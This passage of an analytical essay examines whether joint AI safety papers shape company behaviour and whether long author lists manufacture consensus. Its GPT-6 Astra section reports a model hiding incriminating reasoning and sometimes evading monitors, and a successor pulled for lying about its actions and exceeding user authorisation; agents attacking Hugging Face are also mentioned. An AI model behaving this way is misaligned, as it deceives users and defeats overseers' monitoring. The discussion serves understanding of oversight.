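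There is less evidence about the other two laboratories. In his talk, Korbak said that it was "very nice" to see system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussing these considerations, but he didn't say what the cards contained. He had also moved from the UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI by then, so he was partly praising his new employer. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, explained the subject to a wider audience in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief shows that the companies considered the subject important, but not that any of them changed how it trains models.

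### GPT-6 Astra

The request about training and deployment decisions had its hardest test in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes the change as "a substantial decrease".

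OpenAI followed the paper's recommendation by publishing this result, which must have been uncomfortable to include in the launch material for a flagship product. It also gave reasons for going ahead with the launch. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power. It also said that preserving monitorability remained "a core goal of the research program".

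This probably meets the July paper's recommendation that developers weigh monitorability against everything else they know about a model. But Korbak and colleagues' example of an acceptable trade involved a small loss of monitorability, and OpenAI itself called this loss substantial. A reader who took six OpenAI researchers' names on the front page as a sign that the company would keep its models' reasoning readable would have been wrong.

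Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* describes the signatories' different responses to Astra. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that can make models more capable but hide more of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the forty-one authors, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. Korbak attributed the loss of monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in the model's design. He was still "deeply worried" about the loss and said his company had no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

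The dispute matters because the July paper asks developers to consider whether to proceed with a design of this kind and to document the decision, but doesn't say who should judge whether a new design is of that kind. Three of its authors could therefore disagree about Astra without any of them contradicting what he had signed.

Gizmodo also reminded its readers that Pachocki and several colleagues had put their names to the paper. A signature is supposed to put a reputation at stake in this way, and it worked to the extent that a journalist noticed and OpenAI looked inconsistent, but it didn't stop the release. OpenAI made only one stricter commitment, stating in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". According to Gizmodo, the company didn't explain how it might define the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

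Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said this was because the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. She didn't mention a fall in monitorability, so the cancellation may not be a case of a company acting on the signatories' advice.

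OpenAI's published plans come closer to the paper. On 29 September, its post "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" outlined practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful answers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, OpenAI recommended hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its answers, because the model could otherwise learn to make its reasoning look good to the grader. This recommendation is firmer than anything in the July paper, which warns about such training but leaves open whether it might sometimes be worthwhile. However, the post calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it is some way short of a promise.

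In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. That would satisfy the paper's last request if a bad result can hold a model back. In September, a substantial decline in monitorability wasn't enough to hold back the release of Astra.

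### What the paper caused

The paper wasn't necessarily responsible for all this, though nearly all of it happened after July 2025. Many of the signatories were already studying the problem at work. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues had published *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, which showed how training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions. Five of the six OpenAI researchers who signed in July had coauthored that paper, according to the reference list in Korbak and colleagues. Four of the five Anthropic signatories had coauthored another 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, along with two of the endorsers. Researchers at Google DeepMind had published on the subject too.

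OpenAI would probably have developed evaluations of monitorability without the joint paper, since its chief scientist was among the people most interested in the question. By signing, he showed outsiders what he already believed. That is useful for informing officials or competitors, but it is weak evidence that signing changed his mind or his company's plans.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter either. Companies where researchers already cared about monitorability were more likely to have researchers who would sign. If OpenAI turned out to do more about monitorability than DeepSeek, defenders of joint statements might credit the signatures for a difference that may have existed before them. To show that the signatures had an effect, one would need something like an internal decision that cites the paper, or a company that changed course soon after its staff signed and had no other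 reason to.

OpenAI has given other reasons for its largest expansion of monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to much more of its models' activity and paused some training for two weeks. The extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These changes followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The security breach seems to have done more to expand monitoring in a month than the signatures had in a year.

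The same goes for OpenAI's agreement of 16 November to let four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, employed authors of the July paper when it came out. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developer. But OpenAI linked the agreement to commitments it had made under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact between the US government and AI companies. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreement also falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give assessors the same access as employees.

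There is better evidence that the paper influenced other writers. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* introduces a later paper for policymakers on how to keep reasoning readable. It starts from Korbak and colleagues' argument that monitorability may decline or disappear, and focuses on model designs that do without readable reasoning altogether. The July paper contains no requests to governments, so officials who wanted to act on it needed someone to list their options.

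Evidence that the signatures reassured rival companies is harder to find. On 1 December 2026, the Greek technology publication InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) on a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared safety standards with limits on how capable models may become. To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria that focus on whether people can monitor its models. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers take precautions without falling behind less careful competitors, the problem the two laboratories face in the payoff table above.

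OpenAI gave its own recent pause in training as an example. The company said it had lost ground to competitors as a result, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. More than a year earlier, six of its researchers had co-authored a paper with sixteen from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The new proposal would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed a limit, although InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this.

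## The view that these papers manufacture consensus

Critics of long author lists agree with the defenders of joint statements that names influence readers, and for the critics that is the problem. An official who sees forty experts on a front page may conclude that experts agree, when she has only learned that the drafters could find forty people willing to sign. Pieced together from several writers, the charge has five steps:

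1. A few drafters write a text and choose whom to invite.
2. People who disagree decline, or never receive an invitation, and leave no trace in the published paper.
3. The drafters weaken the wording until everyone who remains can sign.
4. The front page shows where the authors work, so readers give the text a weight that the employers never agreed to lend it.
5. Journalists report that experts, or their companies, agree.

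A paper can manufacture consensus without anyone lying. Each author may sincerely hold the view, and the drafters may have invited only the colleagues they respect most.

### The geneticists' radiation limit

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian of biology John Beatty examined a similar case in an official committee. In the 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation the public could acceptably receive. The geneticists agreed that radiation causes harmful mutations, but not on how much damage a given dose would do. In 1956 they nevertheless recommended a single limit, an average dose to the reproductive cells of 10 roentgens above natural background before the age of thirty.

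Beatty argues that the geneticists' concern for their credibility and authority affected how they weighed reaching agreement against reporting their disagreements accurately. He uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which the members of a group let a statement stand as the group's position whatever each privately thinks. The members know they have done this, but outsiders can't distinguish it from shared belief.

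In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore add that a lack of unanimity is no reason to distrust a group of scientists. They think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that discussion is better when it includes a minority the others can't simply dismiss.

The Academy's geneticists had to produce a number with colleagues they had not chosen. Nobody is appointed to write an AI safety paper, and a researcher who disagrees with it can stay out. Disagreement is therefore more likely to be lost before the writing starts than during it. Beatty's case shows that experts sometimes hide their differences from the public, but it is weak evidence about drafters who choose their co-authors.

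### What critics of AI safety research claim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have criticised joint statements on AI since March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), they agreed with the signatories that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were serious concerns, but complained that in each case the letter described a speculative future problem and ignored the harm already happening. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that experts have no sound method for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

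In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan also responded to this statement, with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that the greatest risks from a technology tend to come from the people who control it.

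Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson are more concerned with who sets the agenda. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, they observed that companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and that governments were also starting to fund safety work. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for research on the people and institutions around AI systems as well as on the systems.

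Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she argued that wealthy donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had funded much of the AI safety field and some of the companies building AI. If she is right, a paper that lists a dozen institutions may represent far fewer funders.

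Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give a more detailed account in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that these practices sustain a single community whose members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An author list could therefore include people from all three kinds of organisation who belong to the same community.

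Other researchers have studied companies' influence on machine learning as a whole. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) and found increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

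These writers mostly explain how a field could come to share an outlook, which makes it plausible that drafters invite people who already agree with them. But none of this work identifies a paper whose drafters turned away a dissenter or weakened a sentence to get someone to sign, and much of it is about open letters or funding, not coauthored papers.

### Who is missing

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and they ask policymakers to prepare. The twenty-two authors include Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and has often dismissed fears of runaway AI, is not an author, as the Romanian news site HotNews pointed out in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște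 o „explozie” periculoasă*. HotNews didn't say whether he had declined or whether anyone had asked him.

Readers would need to know how many researchers declined to sign a paper to judge how common its view is. Suppose the drafters keep writing to researchers chosen at random until twenty-two accept, and that everyone who agrees with the text accepts. They will need about 44 invitations if half of all researchers agree, and about 220 if one in ten does. The front page lists twenty-two names in both cases, and the number of refusals isn't published.

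Real drafters don't choose at random, so even a published count of refusals would make a view look more popular than it is. (Some refusals would also mean only that the person was busy, or that her employer had said no.)

Readers can also check the reference list for missing opponents. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of rapidly self-improving AI rest on implausible assumptions about growth, and that the leading philosophical defences of them fail. Chan and colleagues don't cite the paper, though Hilary Greaves, one of the twenty-two authors, had a good chance of knowing it. She was the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published it. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor's research on how unreliable AI agents are, but not *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the two argue that AI will change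 society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools.

The paper does include the objections. Chan and colleagues describe four things that could slow an intelligence explosion, including diminishing returns to research, and call the evidence mixed. They also concede that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But a reader wouldn't learn from this discussion that some experts find the objections decisive.

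Critics sometimes take part, too. Chan and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence led by Bengio. Its long list of contributors includes S. Kapoor, A. Narayanan and A. Nelson, evidently the same three people, who were willing to appear beside Bengio and Hinton on a document about AI risk. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, which may have made it easier to join.

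### Speaking only for the authors

Defenders can reply that a paper need only represent its authors' views. Nobody expects a physicist with a new theory to list its opponents as coauthors, or to report how many colleagues declined to sign on. Chan and colleagues write "we argue" and don't claim that the field agrees with them. On this view, a reader who takes twenty-two names for a consensus has misread the paper, and anyone who disagrees can write their own.

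Large groups of researchers in psychology, statistics and other fields have published opposing papers. In 2018 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published two short papers about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers in many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Daniel Benjamin and 71 coauthors proposed lowering this threshold to 0.005 for new discoveries. They calculated that a result with a p-value just under 0.05 favours a real effect by only about three to one. Daniël Lakens and 87 coauthors answered in *Justify your alpha* (alpha is the technical name for the threshold). They said that researchers should choose a threshold to suit each study and explain the choice, instead of adopting a new default.

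A journalist who had seen only the first paper could have correctly reported that seventy-two researchers wanted a stricter rule, but not that scientists had reached a consensus, since eighty-eight others disagreed. The longer list of authors didn't settle the question, because the right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed discovery. A year later, more than 800 people signed a comment in *Nature* supporting a third position, that scientists should stop calling results "statistically significant" at all.

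AI policy has had rival lists of names too. In October 2023, a week after Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released their consensus paper, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. LeCun and dozens of others signed it, warning against the idea that only tight, proprietary control of AI models could keep people safe.

The reply works well for a paper like Chan and colleagues', but less well when authors call their own text a consensus paper, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues did. It also depends on both sides making the same effort. People who think an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction have a strong reason to spend months organising coauthors, while people who think it a fantasy would usually rather work on something else. The longer list may therefore come from the more worried side even if that side is smaller.

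### How many opinions twenty-two names are worth

Leaving aside the missing opponents, how much evidence the twenty-two names provide depends on whether the authors reached their opinions separately. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word.

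Seven of the twenty-two authors had also signed the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks: Yoshua Bengio, Jeff Clune, Geoffrey Hinton, Sheila McIlraith, Sören Mindermann, Dawn Song and Philip Torr. An official who had read that paper already knew that these seven were worried about losing control of AI. Going by the names in the reference list, six of the twenty-two contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026: Bengio, Hinton, Mindermann, Tom Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry. In total, ten of the twenty-two had put their names to at least one of these earlier documents. Mindermann is listed last on all three documents, which suggests that some of the invitations may have gone to the same contacts.

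Authors who have never worked together can share a mistake if they use the same evidence. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and their estimate depends on one study of how much progress research effort produces. If that study is wrong, all twenty-two authors are relying on the same error.

A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Imagine that each expert estimates some quantity, and that each estimate is the truth plus an error. All the errors have the same variance, *s*², and any two of them have the same correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* such estimates has an error variance of *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number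 of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For twenty-two authors and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this is 22/7.3, or about 3. The table gives the result for other correlations and for *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has forty-eight authors.

| Assumed correlation *r* | 22 authors | 48 authors | Most that any number of authors can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 48 | no limit |
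| 0.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the list adds almost nothing. The drafters would do better to replace a few close colleagues with people who have different training and sources of information.

This is only an illustration. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a single value can't describe a list in which some authors have worked together for years and others have barely met. The formula treats everyone as equally expert. It also leaves out the effect of arguing over a draft, which makes coauthors' opinions less independent but may remove some mistakes. Readers can't observe *r*, because it is the correlation between errors. Experts who all know the right answer will agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that *r* is high.

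The formula's most important omission is how the experts were chosen, and this favours the critics. The formula assumes that someone picked them without knowing their views. If the drafters invited people because they agreed, then even with *r* at zero, twenty-two names would mainly show that the drafters could find twenty-two people who agreed.

### Mild papers and firmer summaries

Drafters who want many authors must either select people who already hold strong views or weaken the text. Suppose that every researcher will sign a text up to some strength between 0 and 10, and that these limits are spread evenly over that range. A text that everyone will sign can be no stronger than the lowest limit in the group, which averages 2.5 for three researchers picked at random and about 0.4 for twenty-two. A strong text with many authors therefore suggests that the drafters chose people who already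 held strong views, while a mild text may be the result of compromise.

Chan and colleagues introduce most of their concrete measures by writing that policymakers "should consider" them. Outsiders who haven't seen the earlier drafts can't tell whether they chose those words to keep a co-author on the paper or because they didn't know which measures would work.

But weakening a text also makes agreement on it more genuine. If all twenty-two authors accept that governments should consider limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, they do agree on that much. Readers get the wrong impression only when someone presents the mild claim as a stronger one.

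This happened, to some extent, in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary on the website of GovAI, the research organisation where Chan and Manning work. According to the paper, policymakers should consider measures such as limits on how far capabilities can increase within a given period. According to the summary, they should urgently prioritise measures such as "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth". The paper also suggests that they consider requiring isolated computer environments for certain evaluations or deployments of automated research systems. The summary extends this to AI research and development generally.

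A summary has to leave something out, and GovAI links to the full paper. But GovAI lists the authors' names below the firmer version, and readers cannot tell from the page whether all twenty-two approved that wording. An article on the Greek site InfoCom closely follows the summary's list of measures and presents them as the authors' proposals.

### What journalists reported

News coverage of Chan and colleagues' paper is a small test of the last two steps in the charge. In eleven reports in seven languages, journalists always attributed the warning to people, never to a company.

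Three reports that relay The Guardian come closest to an exception. HotNews, Digi24's *„Nașii” AI avertizează asupra unei „explozii a inteligenței* and enikos.gr's *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* all open by saying that top executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are warning governments, which sounds more official than "researchers". MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), also based on The Guardian, just lists two authors with their company titles. Four of the eleven reports therefore come from a single newspaper, so the reports in this sample are not all independent either.

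The first sentence of Olson's (2026) Axios report, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft only as places where some of the researchers work. Two other reports describe the paper as if it were a petition. The Israeli site Srugim writes in *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* that more than twenty researchers signed it, and the Chinese business journalist 董 calls it a warning that twenty-two top scientists signed jointly, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

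At least three of the eleven told readers that authors were writing in a personal capacity: Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, and two articles by InfoCom. Olson and HotNews left this out. One of the InfoCom articles, *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026), also reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, as employers, declined to comment on the paper and that Anthropic didn't answer. Readers who assumed that these companies supported the paper had no company statement to base that on.

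Meta's presence in that list is odd, because the paper's front page doesn't name it. Only four of the twenty-two authors list an AI company there: one from OpenAI, one from Microsoft and two from Anthropic. Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley. But Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, introduced her by her Meta title. Journalists were right to connect Meta with the paper, since Song's employer has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but their reports show that a careful byline doesn't control which companies readers will associate with a text.

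Some reports imply a connection by the order in which they present facts. HotNews, Digi24 and MK.ru describe the authors' call for independent auditors inside AI companies, and soon afterwards mention that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to independent evaluation. Both statements are true, but the companies agreed before the paper came out, and a quick reader could think they were following its advice.

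Journalists varied more in how much of the authors' doubt they conveyed. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Stan kept the word "tentative", and Olson covered the obstacles in a separate passage. 정 left out "tentative" but still told Korean readers that AI could, rather than would, automate most such projects within two years.

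VentureBeat gave the chain-of-thought paper of July 2025 the sort of headline critics worry about, announcing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were sounding an alarm. The article itself attributed the warning to scientists at those companies, and TechCrunch's headline credited "research leaders". On this evidence, critics are mostly wrong about what journalists write in their articles but occasionally right about the headlines, which are all that many people read.

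### How readers respond to agreement

Even accurate reporting may mislead readers who don't ask where agreement comes from. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested this in four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Participants read several sources that supported the same conclusion, either with separate evidence or by all relying on a single original source. They were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even if they had just said that independent sources deserve more belief.

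That suggests readers are unlikely to count twenty-two names as only three. It also applies to the news coverage, since a reader who saw the phrase about top executives on three sites would probably not guess that it came from one newspaper.

An impression of agreement may not change what people want governments to do. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this with 10,527 participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Telling people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of that agreement by about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect. Their own beliefs about the climate moved by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and the message did not directly increase their support for public action.

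If AI papers work the same way, long author lists may persuade the public that experts agree without adding much support for the policies the papers propose. Officials might respond differently, because they often have to act on advice they can't check. The climate message was also accurate. Researchers had surveyed climate scientists and reviewed thousands of papers to find out how many agreed. A list of twenty-two authors comes with no such count, and the participants in Yousif, Aboody and Keil's experiments would probably not have noticed that it was missing.

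## What the named authors contributed

Defenders of long author lists assume that everyone named did real work on the paper, while critics suspect that drafters added some names to impress readers. Outsiders rarely have enough evidence to tell who is right about a particular AI paper. There is more evidence from medicine, where researchers have surveyed authors about their coauthors since the 1990s.

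### Guest authors in medicine

In 2011 Joseph Wislar and three colleagues at the medical journal *JAMA* published *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*. They wrote to the corresponding author for each of 896 articles that six leading medical journals had published in 2008, and 630 replied. They counted an author as honorary if their contribution fell short of the medical editors' criteria for authorship. Of the articles with usable answers, 17.6% had at least one honorary author. The figure was 25% for research reports, 15% for reviews and 11.2% for editorials.

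The reported rate of honorary authorship depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. In *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (2024), Meursinge Reynders and colleagues combined results from nineteen surveys, all of which they rated as low in quality. When researchers asked about honorary authors without mentioning any criteria, 26% of respondents thought that their paper had one. When researchers referred respondents to the ICMJE criteria, 18% did. When researchers asked what each coauthor had contributed and compared the answers with the criteria themselves, the figure was 51%. These surveys covered different people, but the gap suggests that many authors don't think of a colleague as an honorary author even when their own description of her work shows that she didn't meet the criteria.

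Lozano cites a survey in which 32% of radiologists said someone had asked them to include an honorary author. In another, about 20% of American chemists had learned that they were listed as authors only after the paper was published. Half of the chemists said they had not received an authorship or acknowledgement they deserved, so author lists can also leave out people who should be on them.

These rates may not carry over to AI policy papers. A medical author counts as a guest because she fails a rule her field has adopted, whereas people writing an AI policy paper may announce a looser rule, as Brundage and colleagues did. The pressures differ too. A junior radiologist may find it hard to refuse the head of her department, but co-authors on a policy paper often work for different institutions and have no power over each other's jobs. On the other hand, a famous name probably helps a policy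 paper more than it helps a report on kidney scans.

The number of authors also matters, because Wislar and colleagues counted articles with at least one honorary author. Suppose that a medical research paper has six authors and that each has the same independent chance, *q*, of being a guest. If a quarter of such papers have at least one guest, then 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶ = 0.25, and *q* is about 4.7%. With twenty-two authors and the same *q*, the chance of at least one guest rises to 65%. That sounds damning, but it amounts to an average of one guest per paper. (Real guests are unlikely to be independent, since a drafter who invites one celebrity may well invite several.)

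### What contribution statements can hide

A contribution statement should show directly what each named author did, but it may be unreliable because the coauthors write it themselves and usually have to keep working together afterwards.

In *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) studied how researchers in data visualization and human-computer interaction (HCI) feel about contribution statements, which are uncommon in both fields. Twenty-one researchers took part, from doctoral students to full professors. Each chose a paper they had recently submitted with others and listed what every author had done, first in free text and then using the fourteen CRediT roles. They then commented on the exercise and on whether such statements are worthwhile.

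Some participants expected contribution statements to discourage gift authorship and to show when students had done most of the work. One had written down their own contributions to argue for being first author on a paper. Others doubted that a statement could overcome a difference in rank. One participant observed that if a supervisor disagrees with a student's account of who did what, the supervisor has the final say.

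Solen and colleagues describe how contribution statements, which nobody checks, can be wrong even when no one means to deceive. By the end of a project, people forget who did what. In a pilot of the survey, some participants changed their earlier answers after the CRediT roles reminded them of work they had left out. Coauthors may find it awkward to show that one of them did much less than the rest, and students may credit a supervisor with extra roles to stay on good terms.

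The study shows that these pressures exist, but not how often they change a contribution statement. The researchers recruited mainly through McNutt's recent collaborators and their contacts, and one person who objected to such statements declined to take part. Participants complained that CRediT captures theoretical contributions poorly, which would be a bigger problem for a policy paper than for a software study.

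The contribution statement in their own paper is a better example than a list of roles would be. In a short paragraph, they explain that McNutt designed, ran and funded the study, that he and Solen analysed the answers and wrote much of the text, and that Willett, who had started as a participant, joined later because of his expertise. CRediT would not record when or why he joined.

Stating each person's contribution could be very awkward on a policy paper with a Nobel laureate among its authors. A thirty-year-old drafter who had persuaded the laureate to join would be reluctant to print that the laureate had sent two comments by email. To avoid embarrassing anyone, the drafter could list the contribution as "review and editing" instead.

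### The twenty-two authors

The intelligence-explosion paper by Chan and colleagues is a good test of how much an outsider can learn about each author's contribution, because its authors have such different jobs. The front page lists their affiliations.

| Affiliation | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University, in some cases with an institute as well | Bariach, Barto, Bengio, Clune, Graepel, Greaves, Hinton, McIlraith, Mindermann, Song, Torr, Winter | 12 |
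| Institute or other organisation outside a university | Chan, Davidson, Eth, Hammond, Manning, Sastry | 6 |
| AI company | Clark (Anthropic), Horvitz (Microsoft), Pachocki (OpenAI) | 3 |
| University and AI company | Korinek (University of Virginia and Anthropic) | 1 |

Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) told Brazilian readers that the twenty-two came from companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but eighteen of them list no company. (Song is one of the eighteen, because the front page doesn't mention her reported job at Meta.)

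Only Alan Chan, who is listed first, and Sören Mindermann, who is listed last, have asterisks by their names. They probably led the project, since in many fields the first author does the most work and the last supervises it. But an asterisk can also mean equal contribution or mark the corresponding authors, and nothing in the main text, acknowledgements or endnotes explains the asterisks here.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the same subject, marks six authors with an asterisk, defined as "Workshop co-organizer and/or lead drafter". This is more helpful, although "and/or" leaves unclear whether each person organised the workshop, drafted the report, or did both.

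The names between Chan and Mindermann are not in alphabetical order. Fame may have affected the order, since most of the best-known people are in the first half of the list. Computer science papers commonly list names by contribution, and it is possible that Andrew Barto, in third place, did more than Tom Davidson, in twentieth. But Davidson wrote or co-wrote five of the works the paper cites, and none of the cited works are by Barto, who shared a Turing Award for his research on reinforcement learning.

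Author order affects which names readers see when a list is shortened. On GovAI's website, the summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues names the first eleven authors, then Sam Manning, who works at GovAI, and ends with "et al." It omits Mindermann, despite his asterisk, as well as Davidson and Daniel Eth. 董 presented the paper in a headline as Hinton's first on the subject, although he is fifth of twenty-two authors.

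The acknowledgements show that expertise alone didn't determine who was listed as an author. Chan and colleagues thank GovAI staff for their comments, as well as Ryan Greenblatt, Anson Ho, Cheryl Wu and Tom Cunningham. Ho co-wrote the study behind the paper's main estimate of how fast AI progress could accelerate. Wu co-wrote the analysis it cites on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and Wu worked on another paper it uses about the economics of self-improving AI. These people may well know more about the evidence than some of the authors do. If they only gave feedback, leaving them off the byline was correct under the medical editors' rules, but the same rules would also exclude any listed author who only gave feedback.

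The main text, acknowledgements and endnotes contain no contribution statement and no declaration of interests (a note disclosing jobs, shareholdings or funding that could influence the authors). They also contain no statement that anyone was writing in a personal capacity. The authors evidently said this elsewhere, because Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that they stressed it.

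### What laboratory authors could add

Much of the paper's evidence comes from inside companies. Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues take these figures, and similar statements from OpenAI and Google, from published reports that any outsider could have quoted.

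It isn't obvious what counts as a completed piece of research, or how much supervision is still "high-level", but an insider could have explained both. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it had used its own models to rate the work. Jack Clark could presumably have told his coauthors how far to trust those ratings. If he did, their confidence in the figure is better evidence for it than a citation alone, but readers can't tell whether he did.

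The same problem affects Chan and colleagues' estimate of how many human researchers OpenAI's computers could replace once AI systems reach expert level. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens to attempt what takes a person up to a working day. Dividing the two gives twenty million researchers. The number of tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range from two million to two hundred million.

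They follow a method that Denain and colleagues published in October 2025, and cite no OpenAI document for the company's capacity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is the fourth author. He may have supplied the figure of 10¹³ or confirmed that it was about right, either of which would make the estimate more reliable. He may also have kept quiet because the true number is confidential, in which case the estimate is no more reliable than anyone else's guess.

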